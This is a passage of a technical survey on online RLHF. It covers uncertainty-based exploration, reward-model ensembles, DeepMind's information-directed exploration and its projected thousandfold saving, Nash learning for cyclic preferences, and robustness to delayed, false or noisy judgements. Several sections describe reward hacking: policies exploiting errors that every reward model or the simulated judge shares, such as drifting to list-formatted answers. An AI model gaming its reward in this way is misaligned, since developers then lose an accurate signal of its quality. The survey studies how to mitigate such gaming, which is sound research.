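*Greedy* sampling uses the best current estimate without adding a bonus for uncertainty. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) argues that this is enough for efficient learning, and compares greedy sampling with optimistic methods in small simulations with six possible responses and linear scores.

The KL penalty explains how this can be consistent with the proof that online DPO can need exponentially many rounds. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalty keeps the probability of every response at no less than $e^{-1/\beta}$ times its reference probability. At $\beta=1$, each response keeps at least 37% of its reference probability, so the policy continues to try all responses without a bonus. The guaranteed share falls to one part in 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$ and is practically zero at $\beta=0.02$. A bonus therefore matters most when the developer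 allows the policy to move far from the reference and good responses are rare at the start. The mathematics problems in the GEB experiment fit that description. Most ordinary chat prompts don't, which would explain why gains on chat benchmarks have been so small.

### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

A penalized policy trains on a cautious estimate instead of the average one. With an ensemble whose scores for a response have the mean $\bar r$ and the standard deviation $u$, the usual choices are

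$$\bar r-ku,\qquad \bar r-\lambda u^2,\qquad \min_k r_k.$$

The first is a lower confidence bound, the second is a variance penalty, and the third is the lowest score from any ensemble member. For the two responses at the start of this section, the first formula ranks B above A only if $k$ is above 0.62. The right multiplier depends on how extensively training searches for high-scoring responses. The highest of eight independent errors averages 1.4 standard deviations above zero, and the highest of a thousand averages 3.2. A penalty strong enough for picking the best of eight responses can therefore be too weak for reinforcement learning.

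Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested the lower-tail approach in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. A large reward model stood in for true human preferences, and smaller ones were trained on its labels, a quarter of which were wrong. When the learner picked the highest-scoring of many responses, using lower-tail scores almost eliminated reward hacking and improved the true reward by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning, these scores reduced reward hacking, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it.

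*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), or PURM, estimates uncertainty without an ensemble. It gives each response a bell-shaped distribution of rewards and treats the response as uncertain if its distribution overlaps heavily with those of other responses. For example, two distributions with means two points apart overlap by 5% if both have a standard deviation of 0.5, and by 62% if both have a standard deviation of 2. Training subtracts a penalty based on this overlap from the reward. In the reported experiments, reward hacking began much later and the final reward was higher. But PURM, like the distributional rewards discussed earlier, mainly measures how much judges disagree, so it can penalize familiar responses and miss unfamiliar ones.

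A penalty for uncertainty helps only if uncertain scores are less accurate. The test from *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (UARM), described earlier, is therefore a reasonable minimum check before a developer applies one.

The distance penalty can also do the work. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, describe a 2025 result by Huang and colleagues, who added a *chi-squared* term to the KL divergence and found less reward hacking than with KL alone. The chi-squared divergence is

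$$\chi^2=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1.$$

If the reference model wrote the responses that people judged, the number of judgements on $y$ is roughly proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, so the variance of the estimated reward for $y$ is roughly proportional to $1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. If the errors on different responses are also independent, the sum in the formula is proportional to the variance of the policy's estimated average reward, so the term penalizes this variance without needing an uncertainty estimator.

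Suppose the reference model writes a response once in a thousand times, and the response's estimated reward is one point above all the others. With the KL penalty alone and $\beta=0.1$, the best policy writes this response 96% of the time. With the mixed penalty at the same strength, it does so 0.5% of the time. The mixed penalty therefore keeps an overrated response from dominating the policy's output if the estimate is wrong, but it also removes nearly all of the improvement if the estimate is correct.

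### Errors that every model shares

An ensemble measures only the errors on which its members differ. Suppose each member's error on a response has a standard deviation $s$, and any two members' errors have a correlation $\rho$. The typical spread between the members is then $s\sqrt{1-\rho}$, while the error of their average is

$$s\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}}$$

for $K$ members. With $s=1$, $\rho=0.9$ and five members, the spread is 0.32 and the actual error 0.96. With a hundred members the spread is the same and the error is still 0.95. A developer could multiply the spread by three, but the correlation is not the same for every response, and the worst case is an error that all the members share completely, for which the spread is zero.

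Eisenstein and colleagues saw the effect on training even with their separately pretrained ensembles. In dialogue, for instance, policies drifted towards answering in lists because every reward model had learned to associate lists with helpful answers. Subtracting the disagreement can't prevent this, since the models agree. It may even make policies rely more on such shared errors, because the penalty lowers the reward for other ways of inflating the score.

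New judgements can correct an error that all the models share if a judge sees the responses it affects. A learner that asks only about pairs on which its models disagree will rarely show a judge those responses. This is a reason to add some randomly chosen comparisons of the current policy's responses, even when a selection rule looks more efficient.

### Adding during collection, subtracting at the end

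The two signs apply at different stages, so a learner could in principle use both. It would train one policy with a bonus to write responses for the judges, and another on the same comparisons with a penalty to answer users.

All the language-model experiments with bonuses in this section (XPO, SE-POPO, GEB and DEPO) keep the bonus in the loss until the last update. The released policy is therefore still being pushed away from the usual answers of its reference model or opponent when there is nothing left to explore. This may be one reason XPO and SE-POPO give longer answers. Setting the bonus to zero in the final round would be a simple first test. The theoretical version of XPO has a different safeguard, which is that it returns whichever of its policies does best on validation data.

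In VPO, Cen and colleagues use one formula that adds the value term when the learner can collect new comparisons and subtracts it when the dataset is fixed. Asghari and colleagues use uncertainty to select pairs, but they train the policy on the reward model's point estimate. Their "affirmative nudge", a small amount added to each training signal, is a separate device covered in the account of their complete system.

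The closest combination is theoretical work by Wu and colleagues, who add an explicit uncertainty bonus to the reward and allow many distance penalties, including the mix of KL and chi-squared. The judge compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, as Li and Yan also propose. Regret grows only as $\log T$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bonus steers the learner towards unfamiliar responses, and the chi-squared term limits how much probability any of them can gain before the reward estimate has improved. But both act on the same policy in every round, so users would see the exploration too. Computing the bonus also requires a search in each round for the pair of reward functions that agree on past comparisons and differ most on the new one. Wu and colleagues consider this search demanding, so they propose a second algorithm that avoids it and explores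 according to how sensitive the best policy is to changes in the reward.

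## Complete online systems and what they achieved

In March 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its complete online system needed less than a tenth as many comparisons as offline training, and projected a thousandfold reduction at larger scale. The system combines an ensemble, a selection rule and a way of training the policy. Two earlier systems used most of these parts, and their results help to assess the new claims.

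### A reward model that learns while the language model stays fixed

In 2024, Dwaracherla and colleagues sent a judge 32 pairs of responses per round, then trained ten small networks on the latest 3,200 comparisons, using Gemini Nano's frozen features as input. To answer a new prompt, the system sampled 100 responses from Nano and returned the one with the highest estimated score. This *best-of-N* method avoids the instability of reinforcement learning, but its answer can never be better than the best of the 100 responses.

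The simulated judge was a reward model, built on the larger Gemini Pro, that matched human choices on about 75% of held-out comparisons. It sampled each choice from Bradley-Terry probabilities, so a single comparison was weak evidence. Two judgments of the same pair matched only 62% of the time on average, as they would if the judge favored one answer with 75% probability on every pair.

With double Thompson sampling, the learner needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match the win rate that random pairs reached after 30,000. The variance rule, which the 2026 system also uses, did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it uses comparisons to reduce uncertainty that doesn't matter, such as uncertainty about the exact score of a response already known to be poor.

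For one prompt tracked through training, the simulated judge preferred the first of two responses 57.5% of the time. After 40,000 comparisons, a learner without uncertainty estimates still favoured the second response. The learner with double Thompson sampling was also wrong for a while, but its upper confidence bound for the first response stayed above 50%, and it eventually came to favour that response. This is a single example, and the two responses were close in quality.

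All the learning curves flattened, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed to the reward model's limited capacity. But the percentage of comparisons saved seemed to grow with the amount of data, and they speculated that billions of interactions might reduce the number of comparisons needed by several orders of magnitude. The 2026 paper made a numerical projection based on a similar idea.

### SEA trains the policy as well

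*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied Thompson sampling to a language model that changed throughout training. Its system, SEA, draws twenty responses from the current policy and picks one of twenty reward heads at random. The response that head scores highest becomes the first in the comparison. The second is the response whose predicted preference against the first varies most across the heads. After every 128 comparisons, SEA trains the policy for one step with DPO or a similar method.

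After the first 1,000 comparisons, SEA also uses randomly picked heads to label about 30% of the pairs that the policy learns from. These labels require no judgements, and they push the policy to write responses that at least one plausible reward model rates highly. This addresses the problem from the previous section that a selection rule can't pick a response the policy almost never writes.

Liu and colleagues tested SEA on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and a budget of 50,000 comparisons. An eight-billion-parameter Skywork reward model judged each comparison, always choosing the response it scored higher. SEA matched the win rates of online DPO on random pairs with two to five times fewer comparisons, and its final win rate was higher at all three sizes. XPO did slightly better than random pairs with the smallest model but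 worse with the larger ones. The selection rule by Muldrew and colleagues helped a lot with the smallest model and hardly at all with the largest.

Tests that removed parts of the system used the smallest model. Choosing pairs with the ensemble worked better than choosing them at random, and adding the self-made labels improved the result further. A version with a fixed language model, like that of Dwaracherla and colleagues, stopped improving once its reward model had converged, and training the language model as well removed this limit.

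SEA's results also partly reverse the earlier ranking of selection rules. Picking both responses by Thompson sampling gave the best responses during training but the slowest improvement in the final policy. Picking the pair with the most uncertain score gap gave the worst responses during training but a better final policy. SEA's mixture of the two gave the best final policy. Liu and colleagues point out that two equally good responses produce only weak DPO updates, the same effect that limited low-regret rules in ActiveUltraFeedback.

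In a final test, GPT-4o mini replaced the reward model as the judge, and its choices were less consistent. SEA still did best, but XPO now beat random pair selection. The rule by Muldrew and colleagues improved quickly at first but finished behind random selection. The ranking of exploration methods can therefore change with the judge, even on the same task.

### One batch in the DeepMind system

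Asghari and colleagues started from a Gemma model and 200,000 training prompts. Their main method, *information-directed exploration*, runs in the batches described at the start, each with 64 prompts and 16 responses per prompt. The reward model scores all 1,024 responses.

The reward model has a main head, which gives the point estimate, and a hundred ensemble members. The score from member $z$ is

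$$r_z(x,y)=r_0(x,y)+f_z(x,y)+p_z(x,y),$$

where $r_0$ is the point estimate, $f_z$ a small trainable network and $p_z$ a fixed random prior of the kind described earlier. All of them share the features of one large network.

The system sends the judge the pair for which the members' predicted choice probabilities vary most:

$$\arg\max_{y,y'}\ \mathrm{Var}_z\Big[\sigma\big(r_z(x,y)-r_z(x,y')\big)\Big]$$

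Because the rule measures variance in the probability, it ignores disagreement that would not affect the choice. If half of the members estimate the gap between two responses at 4 points and the other half at 8, their predictions are 98.2% and 99.97%, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. If the two halves estimate the gap for another pair at −0.5 and 0.5, they disagree only a quarter as much about the gap, but their predictions are 38% and 62%, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. The rule picks the second pair.

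One of the paper's example prompts is a question about the main reason for Executive Order 6102, a 1933 US order against hoarding gold. In the pair with the smallest variance, the two responses were nearly identical sentences. In the pair with the largest, both gave the same reason, but one supported it with background on the gold standard and the other with quotations from the article. Asghari and colleagues picked these pairs with the reward model's initial parameters, before it had learned from any comparisons. The variance therefore came from the random starting weights and priors, so the rule at first favours responses that the network merely represents differently.

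The judge's 64 choices then update the reward model in two steps. The first adjusts the point estimate, including the shared features. The second freezes those features and trains each of the hundred networks $f_z$ on the same choices, and the priors stay fixed throughout.

Finally, the policy learns from the reward model's point estimate, so it can use more pairs than the judge has compared. Each update sums the gradients over four pairs of responses per prompt and limits the size of the total. The updated policy then responds to the next batch of 64 prompts. Collecting 20,000 comparisons takes about 313 batches.

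### The affirmative nudge

The policy update is a variant of REINFORCE, an old reinforcement learning method. In simplified form, it changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum\big(s(x,y)+\varepsilon\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The reward model produces the signal $s$, which raises the probability of a response when positive and lowers it when negative. The constant $\varepsilon$ is the *affirmative nudge*, a small positive amount added to every signal. For illustration, a nudge of 0.05 would change signals of 0.30 and −0.30 to 0.35 and −0.25.

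Asghari and colleagues introduced the nudge because online training tends to improve a policy for a while and then make it much worse. They call this *tanking* and say they had to overcome it before they could benefit from online learning.

A constant can help even though its effect on the first-order update is zero when averaged over everything the policy might write, because the probabilities of all responses always sum to one. Each batch contains only a few of the possible responses. When training lowers the probability of a bad response, some of that probability can shift to text that the policy has never written and the reward model has never scored. If this happens often enough, the policy can start writing nonsense. The nudge may help prevent this by making the responses in the batch, good and bad alike, slightly more likely compared with text outside it. This also suggests that the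 nudge should be small, because a large one would reinforce whatever the policy happens to write, regardless of quality, and reduce the variety that exploration needs.

### Online updating and exploration

The paper compares information-directed exploration with offline training, periodic training and plain online training, which does not use uncertainty to choose pairs. Offline training had the lowest win rate against the starting model. Periodic and plain online training did better, and information-directed exploration had a much higher win rate than either. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched offline training on 200,000.

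This tenfold saving is the combined effect of online updating and exploration. The learning curves show that both helped, but the paper doesn't give a separate factor for each. The curves also don't fully isolate the effect of exploration, because the exploring system had a larger main head, with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, while the other methods used a single linear layer. Some of its lead over plain online training could come from this more flexible reward model. A run with the larger head and random pairs would separate the two effects.

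SEA gives a rough outside estimate of how much exploration saves. Its two- to fivefold saving was measured against online training on random pairs, so it excludes the benefit of updating online. If exploration saved as much in the DeepMind experiment, online updating and the other changes would account for the remaining factor of two to five. This is only a guess, because the models, tasks and training methods differ so much.

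The saving in judgements doesn't seem to require much more text generation. Sixteen responses to each of 20,000 prompts make 320,000 responses, compared with 400,000 for two responses to each of 200,000 prompts. Scoring and training take additional computing time, but for a developer who pays human judges, a tenfold saving in judgements would be worth a lot of it.

### Where the factor of 1,000 comes from

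The projection says that a million comparisons with information-directed exploration would match a billion with offline training. To get there, Asghari and colleagues fitted the win rate $w$ after $n$ comparisons with the curve

$$w(n)=1-\frac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}.$$

Here $a$ is the number of comparisons at which the policy ties with the starting model, and $b$ determines how fast the share of lost comparisons falls after that. Each method has its own $a$ and $b$.

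Suppose the exploring learner has seen $n$ comparisons and the offline learner needs $m$ to reach the same win rate. Setting the two curves equal gives

$$\left(\frac{m}{a_{\text{off}}}\right)^{-b_{\text{off}}}=\left(\frac{n}{a_{\text{exp}}}\right)^{-b_{\text{exp}}},\qquad m=a_{\text{off}}\left(\frac{n}{a_{\text{exp}}}\right)^{b_{\text{exp}}/b_{\text{off}}}.$$

The gain in data efficiency is $m/n$, so it is proportional to

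$$n^{\,b_{\text{exp}}/b_{\text{off}}-1}.$$

If the exploring learner has the larger exponent $b$, the gain grows as a power of $n$ without limit. This type of curve implies such growth whenever the two fitted exponents differ, so the projected factor is not independent evidence that gains keep growing.

The two published figures show how strong the assumed growth is. The gain rises from about 10 at 20,000 comparisons to 1,000 at a million, which is a hundredfold increase for fifty times as much data. The exponent of the gain is therefore $\log 100/\log 50$, or about 1.18, and $b_{\text{exp}}$ is about 2.18 times $b_{\text{off}}$. Holding the gain at 20,000 comparisons fixed at 10, other ratios give very different projections:

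| Ratio of the exponents | Projected gain at one million comparisons |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 71 |
| 2.0 | 500 |
| 2.18 | 1,000 |
| 2.5 | 3,500 |

Small errors in the measured win rates can change this ratio noticeably. If the offline learner loses 30% of comparisons and its $b$ is 0.1, lowering the losses to 29% would take 40% more data. With 1,000 test prompts, a sampling error of about one percentage point is normal.

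Because of the same slow growth, a factor of 1,000 in data corresponds to a much smaller difference in quality. At $b=0.1$, a thousand times as much data halves the share of lost comparisons, for instance from 30% to 15%, which would still be a substantial improvement.

The projection also goes far beyond the data. A million comparisons is five times the number of training prompts in the experiment, and a billion is 5,000 times. The main risk over such a range is that performance levels off early. The fitted curves approach a win rate of 100%, but a model of fixed size can stop improving before that, as all the learners did in the 2024 experiment. If both methods levelled off at the same win rate, the exploring learner after 100,000 comparisons and the offline learner after ten million, the gain would be a hundredfold at 100,000 comparisons but only tenfold at a million, because the extra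 900,000 comparisons would not improve the exploring learner. If the offline learner instead levelled off at a lower win rate, it would never catch up, and no finite factor would describe the gain.

The measured tenfold reduction in comparisons doesn't depend on any of this. The factor of 1,000 is better read as a hypothesis, which an exploring run with 100,000 comparisons would test. By the same arithmetic, that run should match offline training on 6.7 million comparisons, a gain of about 67 times. An offline run of that size would take a lot of resources even with a simulated judge. Checking whether the exploring learner still follows its own fitted curve would take fewer.

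### One simulator as teacher and examiner

The simulated judge built on Gemini 1.5 Pro also determined the final win rates in the DeepMind experiments. If it overrates confident phrasing, for example, a policy that learns to sound confident gets a higher win rate. All four methods had access to the same simulator, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But part of the measured gain could come from exploiting the judge's errors faster. Oh and colleagues checked for this risk with separate benchmarks.

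The DeepMind paper shows some individual answers. For one prompt, the models had to work out how far a person walked at 10 km/h if walking at 14 km/h would have taken them 20 km further. The model trained offline made an algebra mistake, arrived at 33.3 km and rejected all the answer options. The model trained with information-directed exploration correctly answered 50 km, with a shorter explanation. Asghari and colleagues say they chose simple and extreme examples, so this one shows what an improvement can look like but not how common it is.

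*Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, an issue of the AI research newsletter The Weekly Salt, similarly describes the saving within the simulator as solid but the factor of 1,000 as an extrapolation. It adds that the study collected no fresh human labels and that the same scaling may not hold with real annotators, other prompts or stronger starting models.

Outside researchers can't easily check the results of Asghari and colleagues, who say that their paper doesn't contain enough detail to reproduce the work. No independent replication or trial with human judges was widely known by early October 2026. *AERO* (2026), which cites the paper, also uses ensemble disagreement to direct requests for feedback in online RLHF.

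The negative result by Oh and colleagues, published a month after the DeepMind paper, is compatible with it because they tested only a version of Muldrew and colleagues' rule. Liu and colleagues had already found that this rule's advantage disappeared in their largest model while SEA's remained. The two studies suggest that the choice of rule matters more than whether a system explores at all. Oh and colleagues leave open whether their result holds for models with 70 billion parameters or more.

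A large developer could afford to test the tenfold saving with human judges. At one minute per comparison, the exploring system would need about 330 hours of judging and the offline system about 3,300. Scheduling would be harder, because the exploring system has to wait for its judges after each of the 313 batches. With 64 people on call and five minutes per batch, the waiting would total about 26 hours.

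## When human judgements do not fit the preference model

Suppose people choose response A over B two times out of three, B over C two times out of three, and C over A two times out of three. No scores can reproduce this cycle, because A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A. If people judge each pair 1,000 times, every response wins half of its comparisons. The Bradley-Terry fit therefore gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, with a 95% interval from 47.5% to 52.5%, although people choose the preferred response in each pair 66.7% of the time. With 10,000 judgements per pair, the interval shrinks to between 49.2% and 50.8% but is still centred on the wrong value.

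An ensemble of reward models doesn't help if its members give each response a single score. All the members converge on 50%, so their disagreement goes to zero.

The error can be larger when the learner selects the pairs. If it collects 1,000 judgements on A and B, 1,000 on B and C, and none on A and C, it estimates a gap of 0.69 for each of the first two pairs. It predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, with an interval from 77% to 83%, but people choose A over C 33% of the time.

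Cycles can arise even if every judge is consistent. Suppose a third of the judges rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two of the three groups then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, point out that a population's preferences can be cyclic, and that problems without a single best option arise regularly in practice. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes the same effect in language models' choices, where pooling samples from several consistent orderings produces cycles.

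### A mixture that no response beats

With different numbers, A might beat B 90% of the time, B might beat C 60% and C might beat A 60%. If people judge all pairs equally often, Bradley-Terry gives A the highest score because it wins the most comparisons overall. A policy trained on these scores would mostly write A, although people prefer C to A.

Dudík and colleagues propose a different target, the *von Neumann winner*. It is a set of probabilities $w(y)$ for writing each response, chosen so that the mixture wins at least half the time against any single response $y'$:

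$$\sum_y w(y)\,P(y\succ y')\ge \tfrac12$$

Here the mixture outputs A one time in six, B one time in six and C four times in six. Its win rate against A is $\frac16\cdot50\%+\frac16\cdot10\%+\frac46\cdot60\%=50\%$, and the same calculation gives 50% against B and C.

There is always a way to choose responses at random that wins at least half the time on average against any opponent. This follows from John von Neumann's minimax theorem, because two players who each pick a response and try to win the comparison are playing a symmetric zero-sum game. If one response beats all the others, the random mixture consists of that response alone.

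The von Neumann winner is also unaffected by duplicates. Adding an exact paraphrase of B to the original cycle raises A's average win rate against the other responses from 50% to 56% and lowers C's to 44%, so a ranking by average win rate would now put A first even though no one's preferences have changed. In the von Neumann winner, B's share is simply split between the two copies. This property is useful for language models, which write many near-duplicates.

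When there are prompts, Dudík and colleagues treat each policy as an option and look for a mixture of policies. Their fully online method runs two copies of a bandit algorithm against each other. Each copy picks one of the two responses and counts a win as its reward. Because this method needs memory for every policy, they also give methods whose computational requirements grow only with the logarithm of the number of policies.

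### Nash-style training of language models

Researchers call the version for language models *Nash learning from human feedback*, because the mixture is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes it in two steps. The learner first fits a model that takes a prompt and two responses and predicts which one the judge will prefer, then searches for the equilibrium policy under that model.

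The preference model has to be able to represent a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes one that gives each response a vector $v$ instead of a score and computes a number from two vectors that changes sign when the responses swap places. With two entries per vector, this can be

$$s(y,y')=c\,(v_1v'_2-v_2v'_1),\qquad P(y\succ y')=\sigma\big(s(y,y')\big).$$

Three vectors of length one, spaced 120 degrees apart, give $s=0.69$ for each step around the circle when $c=0.8$. This reproduces the cycle at the start of the section exactly.

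To keep the policy near the reference model, both players pay the usual KL penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\;P(\pi\succ\pi')-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the solution a regularized von Neumann winner and defines it for the contextual dueling bandit from earlier sections.

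Finding the equilibrium is harder than maximizing a reward. A policy that always switches to the best reply to its latest version would cycle from A to C to B and back to A. Many algorithms guarantee only that the average of all policies during training approaches the equilibrium. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) notes that deploying that average takes enormous storage and computation, so the final policy itself should converge.

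Exploration is a problem here too. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) construct a case in which INPO, a standard iterative method, rarely samples the responses that would expose its weaknesses. Their bound implies that, with probability at least one half, INPO remains a fixed distance from the equilibrium after 33,000 samples at $\beta=0.02$ and after 9 billion at $\beta=0.01$. Their algorithm trains a second policy to find opponents about which the data so far provide little information, and adds a term that keeps the main policy close to its previous version. Its regret bound does not depend exponentially on $1/\beta$, but the algorithm needs about a million comparisons in round 100.

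They ran a lighter version on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. Its best setting scored 47.9% on AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 45.8% for INPO and 40.8% for XPO, the exploration-bonus method described earlier. At INPO's best setting, the new method scored 44.3%, slightly below INPO. With the largest training steps, INPO fell below the starting model but the new method did not, so the new method's clearest benefit was stability.

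None of these gains can come from handling cycles, because the training judge was a Skywork reward model that gives each response a single score. The same problem affects Direct Nash Optimization, which Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) reimplemented in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. For each prompt, the policy writes several responses, GPT-4o adds one of its own and rates them all, and DPO trains the policy on pairs with a large difference in rating. Each response gets one rating, so the judge's preferences can't form a cycle either.

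Three rounds of training raised the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3% for a Llama model and from 6.8% to 18.4% for a Mistral model. Leaving out GPT-4o's responses lowered the win rate by 6 to 10 points, as did each of two other changes, so part of the gain probably comes from learning from a stronger model. GPT-4o was also the final judge, and each result comes from a single run. Nash-style training may be a good way to run iterative DPO, but these experiments don't show that people's preferences require it.

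### Judges who differ in unrecorded ways

Suppose 70% of judges prefer A to B with probability 0.9, and the other 30% do so with probability 0.1. The pooled probability is $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.1=0.66$, which describes neither group. The von Neumann winner doesn't help the minority, because A wins the pooled comparison and so the von Neumann winner puts all its probability on A.

If every judge answers only once, two groups with different preferences produce the same data as one group in which everyone prefers A with probability 0.66. Repeated answers can distinguish the two cases. When the same judge answers two equivalent questions independently, the answers agree 82% of the time if there are two groups and 55% if there is one.

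Pooling also loses the strength of preferences. Suppose A is one point better than B for 70% of judges and four points worse for the other 30%. On average A is half a point worse, but it wins 52% of the comparisons because even a very strong preference counts for at most one vote. The average is meaningful only if a point means the same to every judge, which can't be established from comparisons.

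*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2024) shows that ordinary preference learning ranks responses in such cases by their average win rate, not their average score. Its method uses distributional rewards of the kind described earlier, given as either a mean and variance or probabilities for a list of score levels. A cautious learner can then rank responses by a low percentile of their distributions. In the last example, B is fixed at zero and A's tenth percentile is −4, so the learner picks B.

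One test used existing data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Ranking answers by a low percentile of their predicted score distributions made the reward model less likely to favour harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. However, the spread of a distribution can't be used to identify which judges disagree.

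A mixture model describes the groups directly by giving each group $k$ a weight $w_k$ and its own scores:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sum_k w_k\,\sigma\big(r_k(A)-r_k(B)\big)$$

Software usually fits a mixture model by alternating between estimating which group each judge belongs to and refitting each group's scores. Once the scores are known, a few answers are enough to assign a new judge to a group. In the 70–30 example, a judge who picks B once has a 79% chance of belonging to the minority, which rises to 97% if the judge picks B again. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* uses a mixture model to recover two preference patterns from pooled choices, though the choices came from language models, not people.

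Even after estimating the groups, we must still decide what the policy should do. MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method that Nan and colleagues describe, learns a reward for each group and improves the policy for the group it currently serves worst. But comparisons don't determine the absolute level of a group's scores, so we can't use them to identify the worst-served group. If both groups give B a score of 0, A scores 2.2 for the majority and −2.2 for the minority, and the policy with the highest worst-case score always writes B. If each group's scores for A and B sum to zero instead, that policy writes A and B equally often.

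### Late and missing answers

Annotators may respond late, and users may never respond. The algorithms by Wang and colleagues treat answers that take longer than $M$ rounds as missing and assume the share that arrives in time is known. They record each missing answer as a loss for the first response in the pair. If that response wins 70% of the time and 80% of answers arrive in time, its recorded win rate is 56%. The algorithms correct this by dividing each recorded win by 0.8, which restores the 70% rate on average.

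Leaving out the missing answers would also give 70%, as long as lateness is unrelated to the answer. Suppose instead that people are evenly split, but 90% of those who prefer A answer in time and only 60% of those who prefer B do. A then wins 60% of the answers that arrive. Dividing by the overall arrival rate of 75% also gives 60%, so the correction does not remove this bias.

Wang and colleagues tested their method without human judges, using simulated preferences and 29 prompt-writing tasks in which a prompt's accuracy served as its score. The method had lower regret than filling in missing answers with the learner's own predictions. It also did better than leaving those answers out, which is surprising because the simulated delays didn't depend on the answers. This may be because the method counts pending answers as losses for the first response, which is always the current favourite,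 so the learner tries alternatives sooner.

The learner lowers its uncertainty when it asks a question, before the answer arrives. This discourages it from repeating the question while it waits. But if half the answers never come, a margin based on the number of questions asked is too narrow by a factor of 1.4. Wang and colleagues widen the margins in their proof to allow for delay, and the resulting regret bound grows in proportion to $M$.

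### False answers

A few deliberate falsehoods can do a lot of damage if they concern comparisons unlike any others in the data, because no other answers offset them. Oh therefore gives each comparison the weight

$$\omega=\min\Big(1,\frac{\alpha}{u}\Big),\qquad u=\sqrt{z^\top V^{-1}z},$$

where $z$ is the difference in features and $V$ sums the weighted information from earlier comparisons. The setting $\alpha$ equals $\sqrt d/(C+D)$ for $d$ features, at most $C$ false answers and a measure $D$ of the total delay. With $d=10$ and $C+D=125$, as in one of the simulations, $\alpha$ is 0.025. A comparison with an uncertainty of 0.5 then counts for only 5% of a full vote.

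This reduces the benefit of active selection, because many selection rules are also designed to maximize $u$. The learner queries unfamiliar pairs and then gives the answers little weight. Oh's regret bound is of order $d(\sqrt T+C+D)$, so over 10,000 rounds, 100 false answers add as much to the bound as ordinary learning does. A matching lower bound shows that every algorithm has regret of at least order $dC$ in the worst case.

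In simulations with 25 false answers and an average delay of 100 rounds, the method had lower regret than an earlier one that handled only false answers. The algorithm was given the limits on corruption and delay in advance, which a developer wouldn't know. Oh also warns that the method may filter out legitimate minority feedback as noise. The weight doesn't depend on which response the judge picks, so answers don't lose influence for being unpopular, but they do lose it when they respond to prompts that only a minority writes.

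### Changing tastes and tired judges

If 80% of people prefer A during the first 1,000 comparisons and only 20% do afterwards, a learner that weights all comparisons equally estimates after 250 more comparisons that 68% prefer A. Its margin of error is about three percentage points, although the true figure by then is 20%.

A simple remedy is to multiply the weight of every past comparison by 0.99 each time a new one arrives. The estimate after those 250 comparisons would then be 25%. But old comparisons keep losing weight, so at even odds the margin of error never falls below about seven percentage points, however long the learner runs. A developer also has to choose how quickly to discount old comparisons without knowing how fast tastes will change.

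The sparring method by Dudík and colleagues has a guarantee that holds even if preferences change arbitrarily from round to round. But it compares the learner with the best single policy over the whole period, and if tastes reverse, that policy may suit nobody at any given time. There is little direct evidence on drift in people's preferences about language models. Kirk and colleagues tested personal embeddings that relied on ratings from two years earlier, and drift may have reduced the embeddings' small advantage over the pooled model.

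Tired judges add errors to their judgements. If a judge gives the opposite judgement 20% of the time regardless of the pair, a true preference of 90% appears as 74%, and the estimated gap in log-odds shrinks from 2.2 to 1.0. The ranking of the responses stays correct in this case, but it can change when tired judges favour some kinds of response. For example, if people prefer the longer response 60% of the time but pick the shorter one in the 30% of cases where they are too tired to read, the longer response wins only 42% of the time. Showing the two responses in random order cancels a habit of picking whichever comes first, but it would not correct this bias towards shorter responses.

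Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, cite error rates of 19–37% for crowd workers on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. An error here is a disagreement with a reference such as expert judgements, so some errors may be real differences in taste. They corrupted the choices of a simulated judge and used them to train a small language model with DPO on summaries and dialogue. Below an error rate of 30%, a rise of ten percentage points in errors lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same rise lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even with 45% errors, the trained model beat the starting model more than half the time.

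A stronger KL penalty did not reduce the damage, and more dropout made results worse. Filtering the comparisons by confidence helped with some types of error, but it can also remove honest disagreement, because a comparison that divides people looks the same as one with many mistakes.

### Training for the worst plausible judge

Every correction so far relies on some knowledge of how the answers go wrong. In *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) assume only that each preference probability could be off by up to $\rho$ in either direction, and train the policy for the worst case in that range. Their method extends SAIL, an online method related to DPO, in which the current policy generates both responses.

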